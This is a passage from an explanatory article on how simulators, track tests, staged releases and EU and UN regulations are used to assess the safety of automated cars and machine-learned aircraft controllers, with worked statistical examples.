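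*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests a robot arm on picking up an object and putting it on a plate or in a box. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp without a correct placement. Their method, SureSim, gives the simulator full weight (*β* = 1) and calculates a confidence interval, the range of average scores consistent with the data. The interval is valid even with few tests, provided the scores have fixed limits. Each experiment used 60 pairs, drawn from about 120 real objects.

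| Software and starting positions | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a single task, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same model without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows use the same arm, simulator and software. The simulator could predict trouble at the hardest starting position, but not the smaller differences among the other three. A correlation therefore applies only to a simulator and the particular mix of tests used to measure it.

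The savings are smaller than 1 − *r*² would suggest, probably because SureSim fixes the simulator's weight and because intervals that hold for small samples are wider. To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different placements of the object, since the result of a single run is partly luck. Luck in the real attempt was harder to average out, so even a perfect simulator may have a modest correlation with reality when many tests are borderline.

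The researchers took the additional simulated objects from a different collection than the real ones and removed any simulated object with no real counterpart. If the remaining ones are easier to grasp than real objects, the correction doesn't remove the resulting error, because it only covers differences between a real object and its simulated copy.

Badithela and colleagues also object to the confidence intervals in Sim2Val, which rely on a variance estimated from a small number of pairs. If that estimate is too low, the interval is too narrow. They compared both methods by treating one lighting setting of a simulator as reality and another as the simulation, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two. As they added simulated runs, the intervals from control variates contained the true average less often, while SureSim's intervals kept their stated reliability. This matters for safety claims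 because a method can be efficient on average and still produce intervals that are too narrow. The check is limited, however, because they had only 400 held-out cases from which to calculate the "true" average.

### The limit for rare failures

Luo and colleagues point out that they estimate averages and that rare, severe outcomes need separate treatment. For a failure probability, the real car fails either in a test that the simulated car also fails or in one that the simulated car passes. The first kind can't be more common than simulated failures as a whole, so

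*p*_real ≤ *p*_sim + Pr(*R* = 1 and *S* = 0).

The last term is the probability of false confidence. If *n* pairs drawn from real operation contain no case of false confidence, this probability is at most 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If engineers know that the simulated car collides in exactly one cut-in in a million, and 10,000 pairs contain no false confidence, they can claim that the real car collides in at most 301 cut-ins in a million. If the real car had no collisions in those 10,000 tests, they could have claimed a limit of 300 in a million without the simulator. To lower the limit to two in a million, they would need three million pairs with no false confidence.

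Even if the simulator's failures match the real ones perfectly, the engineers can't show it, because at a rate of one collision per million tests, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 real tests contain none. Without real collisions, they can't calculate how well simulated collisions predict real ones. If neither the real nor the simulated car collides in any pair, the estimated variance is zero and a carelessly calculated confidence interval shrinks to a single point, an extreme case of the problem with Sim2Val's intervals.

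A high correlation for a common measurement doesn't solve this either. The correlation of 0.995 for the closest distance to another vehicle comes from ordinary drives, where that distance averaged about 10 metres. An error large enough to determine whether a close cut-in ends in a collision would hardly affect the correlation.

Engineers can run fewer real tests if they choose pairs where false confidence is most likely. In the severity example, 32 cut-ins in a million have a severity above 4. If 100 pairs drawn from these contain no false confidence, the probability of false confidence among severe cut-ins is at most 3%. Severe cut-ins then add at most 0.03 × 32, or about one collision in a million, to the simulated figure. The total is at most about two in a million, and this estimate requires 100 real tests instead of three million.

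That figure depends on severe cut-ins being as rare on the road as in the simulator, and the 100 tests don't measure how common they are. It also depends on the simulator never wrongly recording a pass in the other 99.997% of cut-ins. The glare collisions in the earlier example would violate that second condition, because they happen almost entirely in cut-ins of ordinary severity.

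## What do test tracks and other physical tests add?

Engineers need physical tests to check a simulator, but these tests can also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. In the cut-in at 20 metres, the simulated car has 1.7 metres to spare because its brakes always slow it by 6 metres per second squared. Real brakes are hot after a long descent and may grip less. If they slow the car by only 5 metres per second squared, the margin is gone. An extra delay of 0.17 seconds from an overheating computer would also use up the margin, and worn tyres, a dirty lens or a loose connector could do the same. But a physical test reveals these problems only if they are present, and a new car with cool brakes on a mild morning may perform as well as the simulated one.

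A test with a modified F-16 fighter jet, the X-62A VISTA, revealed an effect that the engineers' model had ruled out. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a program that overrides a pilot's commands when they would take the aircraft past a safety limit. One limit was on the load factor *N*, the g-force on the pilot, which had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. In their model, the load factor follows the command *u* with a lag *τ*:

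d*N*/d*t* = (*u* − *N*)/*τ*.

In Singletary and colleagues' equation, the load *N* approaches a constant command *u* but never passes it, so limiting the command to 4 g should be enough. But when the pilot pulled hard on the stick in flight, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. They attribute this to the delay between command and response. The lag in their equation can't cause an overshoot, though, so the real aircraft must have responded in some way that the equation leaves out.

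The overshoot was small, and engineers could allow for it by setting a lower limit on the command. The team flew 14 test points in five flights in September 2024. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude and position as well. The team reports success in all 14, so it evidently didn't count the small overshoots as failures.

### A cut-in on the track

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, publishes track tests for driver assistance systems. *Test Scenario Overview* (2020), by the test equipment maker Humanetics, lists two cut-ins from the motorway tests of that time. In one, the tested car drives at 120 km/h and a target moving at 70 km/h cuts in with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, which is a gap of 21 metres. Slowing to the target's speed at 6 metres per second squared would use up 16 metres of that gap, so a car that first noticed the target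 at that moment would have to start braking within about a third of a second to avoid a collision.

The target is a soft dummy car on a low, self-driving platform, so a collision does little damage. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026) requires a dummy that meets an ISO standard, which helps different laboratories run the same test. Instruments in the tested car and the platform record their positions. Humanetics' *Are you ready to pass the new Euro NCAP Grading System* describes how the platform corrects for small deviations in the tested car's speed and lateral position, so that the cut-in starts at the planned gap. After that, the platform should follow a fixed script, because if it kept adjusting to the tested car, it would respond to the car's braking and change the test.

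Repeated runs still differ, because wind pushes the dummy, the road surface warms up and the timing of the car's software varies slightly. The table shows how invented but plausible variations affect the 1.7-metre margin in the cut-in at 20 metres.

| Quantity | Typical variation | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the cut-in | 0.2 metres | 0.2 metres |
| Closing speed | 1 km/h | 0.7 metres |
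| Reaction delay | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 metres |
| Braking | 0.3 m/s² | 0.4 metres |

If these vary independently and follow bell curves, the margin typically varies by 1.0 metre, and about one repeat in 20 ends in a collision. There is an 86% chance that three repeats will include no collisions. If the testers could hold the gap and closing speed exactly constant, the same car would collide in only about one repeat in 200. Testers therefore need accurate position records to tell whether the car or the staging caused a bad run.

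Testers also need to decide when to stop testing. OxTS, which sells measuring equipment, describes a Euro NCAP test in which the car approaches a stationary dummy at increasing speeds until it has completed every run or touched the dummy. This shows roughly at what speed the car starts to fail, but not how likely it is to fail at any given speed, because the testers don't repeat the run that failed.

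### Real vehicles and virtual traffic

Engineers can put a real car or its computer into simulated traffic by replacing some of its signals with simulated ones. Where they insert the simulated signals determines which parts they test.

| Where the simulated signal enters | What the test includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the sensor, for example on a screen | the sensor and everything after it | real light, distance and weather |
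| In the cable between sensor and computer | the computer and all the driving software | the lens, the sensor chip and any dirt on them |
| In the software, as a list of nearby objects | planning and control | all of perception |

The University of Michigan's track tests inserted a list of objects. In the model-car experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues instead replaced or altered the camera image. They gave the simulated sensor the same position as the real one, so they could combine the two images without first correcting for a different viewpoint.

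Each step also takes time. If instruments measure a car's position 100 times a second, the latest value is on average 5 milliseconds old. Rendering a picture at 30 frames a second can add 33 milliseconds, and sending it to the car's computer perhaps 10 more. The total delay is about 50 milliseconds, during which a car closing at 10 metres per second travels half a metre. Real cameras have delays too, so only the difference between the two delays matters. Engineers have to measure that difference, or they may blame the car for the test equipment's delay. They can compensate by predicting where the car will be 50 milliseconds later and rendering the scene from there. Even if the car starts to brake fully in that time, the predicted position is wrong by less than a centimetre.

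Virtual traffic can help engineers locate a fault. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone with a controller trained in simulation to intercept other aircraft. When the drone missed a real moving target, the researchers couldn't tell whether the controller or the perception had caused the miss, so they flew the real drone six times against a stationary virtual target and eight times against a moving one. It was able to intercept them, and the researchers concluded that the controller worked outside the simulator.

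The flights also revealed two differences from training. The controller had trained on 40 to 50 telemetry updates a second, but telemetry in earlier flights had arrived 10 to 20 times a second. Simulated runs ended when the drone reached its target, but in flight the drone passed through the virtual target. In three of the six flights at the stationary target, it then turned sharply to find the target again. The researchers also suspected a bad estimate of the target's position in one flight, but couldn't confirm it because they hadn't recorded the estimate.

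### Smaller vehicles

Many researchers use small vehicles because they are cheap and do little damage in a crash. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) connects physical robots with cameras, lidar and radar to CARLA, a driving simulator. Researchers can add virtual vehicles when a test needs more traffic than their robots can provide.

Tests with miniature vehicles can also include human drivers. In *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026), a person at a driving simulator controls a virtual car in a digital copy of a miniature road layout, and the system combines its position with those of the physical miniature cars. *From Optimizable to Interactable* (2026) describes a setup in which a driver uses a steering wheel and pedals to control either a virtual or a physical vehicle. Unlike a dummy, these drivers can react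 to the tested car. However, they know that nobody will get hurt, so they may take more risks than they would on a real road.

But physical quantities don't all shrink in the same proportion. Suppose engineers reproduce the cut-in at one-tenth scale, reducing the gap to 2 metres and the closing speed to 1 metre per second, but use tyres that allow the same braking of 6 metres per second squared. The model then brakes in 8 centimetres, while a tenth of the full-size car's braking distance would be 83 centimetres. With a delay of 1.0 second, the model has 92 centimetres to spare, equivalent to 9.2 metres at full size, but the full-size car would have only 1.7 metres.

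To get the braking distance right in a one-tenth-scale model, engineers have to divide the full-size car's speed by √10, which reduces 10 metres per second to 3.2. Events in the test then happen √10 times as fast, so the software's delay should fall from 1.0 second to 0.32 seconds. If the model runs the full-size car's software with the original delay, it hits the other vehicle before it starts to brake. A small vehicle is useful for finding software mistakes and comparing test methods, but its crash rate is weak evidence about a full-size car unless engineers have scaled the delays as well.

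### What a controlled site leaves out

Full-size track tests avoid the scaling problem, but there are few of them. If the 14 test points on the F-16 had been random draws from real operation, 14 successes would still leave a failure probability of up to 19% at 95% confidence. But the testers chose the points to challenge particular limits, not at random.

A track is also familiar, with clear lane markings and known objects. A soft dummy doesn't hesitate, wave another driver through or brake because the tested car is behaving oddly. The experimenters usually know what will happen, and the developers may too. Auto Express reports that Euro NCAP has to repeat its tests within exact parameters to compare one car with another. It also has to publish the tests so that carmakers know what it expects, and WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* provides many of the 2026 tests as simulation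 files. Developers can use such files to find real defects, but they can also adjust the software until it passes the listed cases without making it any safer at gaps and speeds between those tested.

Euro NCAP has some protection against this. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) includes both performance predictions and verification tests. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes how laboratories check the claimed performance when they change the speed or starting position, or add clutter, obstructions or glare. If a car passes the standard cases but fails 20% of these variations, ten chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one failure. The protection is weaker if developers can predict which variations the laboratory will choose.

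Some functions need to be tested on public roads. Euro NCAP now checks there whether cars display the correct speed limit, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026), a news item from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). A track with a few clean signs can't show how a car copes with the thousands of damaged, hidden or contradictory signs on real roads.

### Machine-learned pilots in a real jet

Machine-learned software had already flown the X-62A before the safety-limit flights. DARPA, the American defence research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop software for dogfights (close-range air battles). According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the AI agents first fought each other in simulated F-16s. In August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator.

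The teams then had to pass further tests before flying. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, describes a sequence of software-in-the-loop simulation, hardware-in-the-loop simulation and live flight. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that the criteria for its software included winning more than 90% of simulated fights started from an attacking position and losing fewer than 10% of those started on the defensive. These criteria measured how well the software could fight, but not how often it would endanger the aircraft. The testers set separate safety limits at which they would stop an exercise, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

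DARPA had planned to use smaller aircraft first, and the Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* page lists subscale aircraft among the laboratory's contributions to the programme. But DARPA skipped that phase, which its programme manager estimated saved a year or more. DARPA could do this because the X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take over. The aircraft also had an automatic safety system that, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, let engineers update the software and fly it again within hours.

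In December 2022, the Air Force and DARPA flew 12 tests against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations, without listing them. Shield AI gives one example from its early flights, in which the software closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers added this rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

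*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that by the end of its first year of flying, the programme had made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, or almost 5,000 per flight. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that engineers retrained the software daily and often had a new version ready the next morning. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried head-on attacks against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. No safety pilot had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

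This is good evidence that the test team could fly experimental software without an accident, but much weaker evidence about the software itself. Even if a single version had flown all 21 flights without a failure, its failure probability could still be up to 13% per flight, and the software kept changing during these tests. In April 2024, Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Test Pilot School's commander said there was no way yet to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

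Later projects on the same jet replaced more of the simulation with real equipment. In Have Remy, a 2025 project on evading missiles described in Aerospace America, the team trained dozens of programs in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions, moved the best to more detailed simulations, and tried at least five in about six flights against a simulated missile. The programs mostly flew as expected. To go left, however, one program banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre may have been a reasonable way to dodge a missile, but the simulator had no one aboard, so it did not show the effect on a crew.

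The target data were still simulated. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School flew the jet with a real infrared sensor, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights. The company calls them successful but doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the figure shows that the sensor and software can work together, but not how reliably.

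### Release in stages

The X-62A team made the tests harder step by step while a safety pilot stayed on board. Developers of driverless cars can do the same with safety drivers, for instance by adding night driving and then rain once the car has done well in dry daylight. Eventually they have to remove the safety driver. From then on, passengers and other road users are part of a test that most of them never agreed to, so developers need clear criteria for each step.

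Bishop and colleagues propose using each safe stage to justify a larger one. Suppose cars drive 1 million kilometres with safety drivers, and none of them crashes or would have crashed without the driver. At 95% confidence, the crash rate is then at most 3 per million kilometres. If the developer accepts at most one expected crash in the next stage, that stage can be 333,000 kilometres long. If it is also free of crashes, the next one can be 444,000 kilometres, with each later stage a third longer than the last.

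After four such stages, the cars have driven 3.2 million kilometres, enough to show that they crash less often than American drivers, who have a reported crash about every 850,000 kilometres. But a car as safe as those drivers has only about a 2% chance of getting that far without a crash, and one twice as safe has a 16% chance. A workable rule therefore has to allow for some crashes and specify in advance how serious they can be, what happens after one, and which software changes require the car to return to an earlier stage.

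The most difficult step is removing the safety driver for the first time. If safety drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes and the developer counts only the crashes that happen, a million kilometres without a crash is consistent with up to 3 crashes per million kilometres with the driver, but up to 30 without. The developer therefore also has to count the prevented crashes. Engineers usually identify those in a simulator, so a simulator error can lead them to remove the driver too early.

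## When do regulators accept a simulator's results?

Before a carmaker can sell a fully automated vehicle in the European Union, a national authority has to approve the vehicle type. The authority can test a few cars on a track, but much of the evidence it receives is simulated, so it also has to judge the simulator. Part 4 of the third annex to the European Commission's 2022 regulation sets out how to assess the whole virtual toolchain, which is the simulator with its models, data and software, as a single unit.

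A simulation toolchain must be credible, meaning there are documented grounds for trusting it for one stated use. Assessors consider what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the operational design domain (ODD) and the system under test. Their assessment sets an "envelope" within which the manufacturer can use simulated results as evidence.

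### Stating the use

The manufacturer first describes the toolchain, the objective of the tests and the assumptions behind the models. For the cut-in, the objective might be to find out when the planner and brakes prevent a collision on dry, level motorways, at gaps of 15 to 50 metres and closing speeds of up to 15 metres per second. If the simulator gives the software the exact position of the merging car, the manufacturer has to list perception among the limitations. Ten thousand runs without a collision are then evidence about planning and braking, but the safety case still needs evidence that the system will detect the merging car in time.

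The manufacturer also has to justify how large a difference between simulated and real results it will tolerate. An error of half a metre in the stopping point is harmless if the simulated car stops 10 metres short of the other vehicle, but not if it stops 30 centimetres short.

The regulation sorts the models and tools in the toolchain into those that need a full assessment, those the assessor may choose to examine, and those that need none. It bases this on how badly an error could hurt people and how much the simulated results influence the automated system. For example, the brake model needs a full assessment because it determines whether the simulated cars collide, while a program that only draws charts for a presentation probably needs none.

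### Records and staff

Engineers keep changing the simulator as well as the driving software. If they correct the tyre model after 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, the first 6,000 results come from a model they know to be wrong, and an assessor needs records to identify them. The manufacturer therefore has to store every toolchain version that produced certification data, describe the changes between releases, and trace each result to its version and settings. If a model includes randomness, the manufacturer must also state how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly, so that an assessor can ask to see a particular run, such as the only one that ended in a collision.

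The manufacturer also documents the measurements behind the models. These records should show, for example, whether engineers fitted the brake model to data from only one dry afternoon. The regulation distinguishes calibration, in which engineers adjust a model to fit measurements, from validation, in which they check it against the real world. It requires "dedicated scenarios" for validation but doesn't explicitly require track runs that the engineers haven't used for calibration. An assessor should therefore ask whether the engineers set some runs aside for validation.

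People can misuse a good simulator, so the manufacturer has to show why it trusts both the team that validates the toolchain and the team that runs the tests. It can do this by applying ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, or something similar. The authority may not substitute its own judgement of the staff for the manufacturer's. Apparently, it can check that a process for training engineers exists, but cannot reject the toolchain because it considers the engineers unqualified.

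The manufacturer has to explain why it trusts the quality of any input that comes from outside the company. This matters most for sensor models, which the manufacturer may be unable to inspect.

### Checking the arithmetic

Verification checks whether the simulator does what its designers specified, which for a model of motion means solving its equations correctly. In the cut-in at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the equations give a braking distance of 8.33 metres. A simulator moves the cars in small time steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and the program uses the speed at the end of the step, it calculates 7.84 metres, which is about half a metre too short and makes the car look safer. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error falls to about 5 centimetres. The manufacturer must estimate such errors and keep them too small to affect the validation.

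Engineers also have to look for inputs that make the model behave unrealistically. For example, a crude brake model may keep decelerating a car after it has stopped, so the car rolls backwards.

The engineers then change the inputs slightly to see which matter most. In the cut-in at 20 metres, a 10% longer reaction delay reduces the 1.7-metre margin by 1 metre and 10% weaker braking reduces it by 0.9 metres, while a 10% error in air resistance would make almost no difference. They should therefore use their track time to measure the delay and the brakes.

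### Comparing the simulator with a real car

For validation, the manufacturer chooses measures, sets a threshold for each and shows that the toolchain meets those thresholds. The regulation suggests detection rates, positions and speeds over time, and events such as the moment when the car starts to brake, but it sets no numerical thresholds. A manufacturer could propose that simulated and real stopping points agree to within half a metre in 95% of track runs, and the authority would have to decide whether that is enough. The authority should ask which runs make up the other 5%, since they may be the ones where another vehicle cuts in close ahead.

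The manufacturer can validate individual models, the vehicle with its environment, the sensors with their environment, or the integrated toolchain, and the regulation accepts "one or more" of these. But separate checks can miss errors that matter only in combination, like the sloping road and the slow brakes in the earlier example. An assessor who wants to rule out such errors needs a test of the integrated toolchain.

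The regulation also requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" outside them. Track tests can't fully establish this. If the simulator matches the real car at gaps of 20, 30 and 40 metres, it will probably do so at 25, but those results are much weaker evidence for a gap of 12 metres, where the car brakes so hard that its tyres may start to slip.

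The authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, but physical tests of the complete toolchain are optional. A separate part of the regulation lists tests for the vehicle itself, including cut-ins by cars, motorcycles and bicycles at different gaps and speeds. Some of these tests must make a collision unavoidable. These unavoidable collisions can reveal simulator errors that a comparison of passes and failures would miss. If the simulator predicts an impact at 4 metres per second and the real car hits the dummy at 7, both runs fail the test, but the simulated brakes or delay must be wrong.

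### From uncertainty to a safety margin

The manufacturer must then estimate how uncertain the inputs, the model's parameters and the model's structure are, and calculate how much the results could change. For the cut-in at 20 metres, the estimates might look like this:

| Source of uncertainty | Plausible range | Margin it could use up |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction delay | 0.95 to 1.05 seconds | 0.50 metres |
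| Braking | 5.7 to 6.3 m/s² | 0.44 metres |
| Tyre model | two models, with different stopping points | 0.30 metres |

If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin, for example by counting a simulated run as a pass only if the car stops well short of the other vehicle. The regulation doesn't specify how to calculate the margin. Adding the three worst-case errors gives 1.24 metres. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be at their worst at once, so they can instead be combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.73 metres. With a gap of 20 metres, the car has 1.67 metres to spare and passes with either margin, but with a gap of 19.5 metres it has 1.17 metres to spare and passes only with the smaller one.

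The manufacturer should also try to separate randomness from ignorance, the two kinds of uncertainty described earlier. Even then, the safety margin doesn't cover an effect that all the models leave out, such as water if both tyre models assume a dry road.

The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook", which it must keep up to date for as long as it uses the toolchain. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on the assessment. A UN regulation on driver assistance, available from EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, so the approach also applies to cars whose drivers remain responsible.

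### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It needed two because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The technical regulation requires no approval system and comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

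Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and make sure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation on a website that tracks vehicle rules, they also have to

- combine virtual, track and real-world tests;
- write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task;
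- monitor the vehicles after release and report problems.

An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This requirement closely resembles the European idea of an envelope.

Neither text relies mainly on pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting group explaining that the rules give more weight to the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than to strict test methods. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, also contrasts the draft's "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. This approach lets regulators cover very different vehicles with one text, but two authorities could reach different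 decisions about the same toolchain. Under the 1958 agreement, a lenient decision in one country can affect the others.

The rules also concern how much of the ODD the tests cover. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Regulation 185 is the first global regulation to require evidence of coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. Even full coverage would leave the remaining risk unknown, for the reasons Zhao and colleagues gave.

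Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members of the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to do so. Even then, it won't enter into force in countries that have objected or have announced that they won't apply it yet. Until it enters into force, it is legally still a draft. Some reports wrongly gave a date about a month after the vote.

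The technical regulation needed no such waiting period, but it doesn't bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of it. If a country decides it can't do so, it tells the World Forum why.

### Confirmatory tests

Under Regulation 185, an assessor can run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence, but how these tests should work is still under discussion. A separate guidance document, which adds no obligations, is supposed to explain the rules, and the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That would be about two months after the regulation takes effect.

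In a proposal for the guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggests that assessors choose tests based on the system, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. Assessors could run some of these tests virtually, within the toolchain's stated scope. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises two proposals from SAE, an engineering standards organisation. In the first, confirmatory tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. The second would let assessors point out scenarios that the manufacturer left out and request evidence about them.

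If an assessor reruns a cut-in on the manufacturer's toolchain as a virtual confirmatory test and gets the same result, she knows that the manufacturer reported it correctly. But the rerun will repeat any errors in the toolchain, so only a physical test can show that the real car would fail a cut-in it passed in simulation. Suppose she chooses 20 simulated passes at random and repeats them on a track. If the real car would fail 5% of all simulated passes, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it would fail 1%, her chance is only 18%. She can improve her chances by choosing cut-ins close to the limit or at the edge of the toolchain's scope.

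GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes what might happen after a failed confirmatory test. The manufacturer would repeat the test. If it got the same result, it would have to fix the problem and provide evidence of the fix. If it got a different result, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

This procedure needs a rule for repeated runs. Suppose the car collides in one out of five attempts at the same cut-in. If the assessor sees a collision and the manufacturer repeats the test once, the repeat has an 80% chance of ending safely. The results would then differ even though both sides tested correctly and the car has a serious defect. Ten repeats would have an 89% chance of reproducing the collision at least once.

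Regulators are also discussing virtual tests for other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to build on the automated driving regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills that auditors need. The European regulation does not set numbers for most of these points. Virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing, according to the workshop's report.

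### The United States, China and Great Britain

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves a simulator before a car goes on sale. In January 2026, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked for public comments on the draft technical regulation, including whether the test procedures were feasible and whether the draft conflicted with American safety standards. The agency has also reported to Congress that it is studying how to verify and validate simulation models of automated driving. If the United States adopted the safety case requirement, it would still have to decide who reviews the safety case and when.

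China is writing more detailed rules. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its delegate described a national regulation based on the draft technical regulation, with added provisions to fit the Chinese system. She said more work was needed. More detailed rules could make assessments more consistent, but could make it easier for manufacturers to tune their software to known tests.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, written so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The European regulation compares overall risk with that of manually driven vehicles in similar services, some of which have careless or drunk drivers. The British standard is therefore stricter in principle, but it makes simulated comparisons harder because engineers must model a careful driver, whereas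 crash statistics cover drivers of all kinds.

### Is approval an experiment on the public?

One objection to the European approach is that cars are approved while their safety is still uncertain, so testing continues on public roads. Authorities can accept a toolchain without a numerical limit on its error, and even a very accurate toolchain can't show how often a car will meet situations that nobody simulated. The test is then completed by monitoring cars in use, while passengers and other road users are exposed to whatever the manufacturer missed.

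Regulators can reply that no test method has to prove safety by itself. Simulation covers many situations, track tests check the simulator, road tests reveal unexpected problems, and monitoring after release catches problems the tests missed. Under the 2022 regulation, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and certain other safety problems within a month. They must also show each year that the vehicles' safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before release.

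The European Union also limits most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit first for automated parking. Vehicles in this category may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in their path. The authority sets the pass/fail criteria for them.

The first year of monitoring could clearly show that a fleet crashes twice as often as human drivers, but it could not reliably show whether the fleet causes more deaths. If 1,500 vehicles each drive 100,000 kilometres, they cover 150 million kilometres. Over that distance, American drivers would have about 176 reported crashes and cause about one death. A fleet with twice the human death rate would still have a 14% chance of causing no deaths, and a fleet with half that rate could easily cause one.

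Monitoring can also test the simulator. If the manufacturer predicted 0.4 collisions per million kilometres, as in the earlier exposure table, the fleet should have about 60 collisions over 150 million kilometres. A count of 120 would be strong evidence that the prediction was wrong. The manufacturer would have to record the prediction before release, because otherwise it could later claim that almost any result fit its assessment.

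The objection is therefore right that approval doesn't settle whether a system is safe, especially when it comes to deaths. But requiring certainty before approval would again mean driving hundreds of millions of test miles, and those also have to be driven on public roads. The practical questions are how quickly the fleet may grow and what would stop it. The registration limit partly controls the growth. The regulation's reporting section sets deadlines for telling the authorities about problems, but it doesn't set a crash rate at which they must withdraw the approval.

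### Reviewing a simulator from the outside

An assessor without access to the source code, the training data or a supplier's sensor model can still learn a good deal by testing the toolchain as a black box. She can ask the manufacturer to repeat a recorded run exactly, compare simple cases with exact solutions, and check that stronger brakes shorten the simulated stopping distance. She can also request the stored version and the measurements behind a particular result.

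A better test of accuracy is a blind prediction. The assessor chooses 30 cut-ins within the stated scope, and the manufacturer submits its simulated results before anyone runs the cut-ins on a track, so it can't adjust its models to fit the track results. If the assessor chose the cut-ins at random and all 30 pass/fail predictions are right, then with 95% confidence at most about 10% of such predictions are wrong. The manufacturer would not have to reveal any code. The regulation doesn't prescribe this test, but it allows the authority to carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain.

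Some problems remain hard for an outside assessor to detect. Track tests can't show whether a traffic model has the right share of reckless drivers, so the assessor needs the data behind that share or an independent source. A neural sensor model might pass every test the assessor chooses and still fail in a kind of road spray missing from its training data. The manufacturer could also have tried 20 versions of a model and kept the one that happened to match best. The regulation requires the manufacturer to store the versions that produced certification data, but doesn't explicitly require it to store the ones it rejected.

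An assessor who can't inspect an important part of a simulator can narrow the range of conditions in which she accepts its results. If the supplier won't explain how its radar model handles spray, she can refuse to count simulated runs on wet roads as evidence about perception. The manufacturer then has to test the real radar in spray, or exclude such conditions from the car's operational design domain (ODD) and show that the car recognises them.

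## Did testing before release predict what happened on the road?

Researchers can compare tests done before release with crash records from after it. Waymo is the best company to start with because it has published both simulation studies from the early years of its driverless service and crash counts from the years since. Its researchers wrote most of this material, but the crash reports behind the counts are public, and independent researchers have used them too.

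### Fatal crashes with one driver replaced

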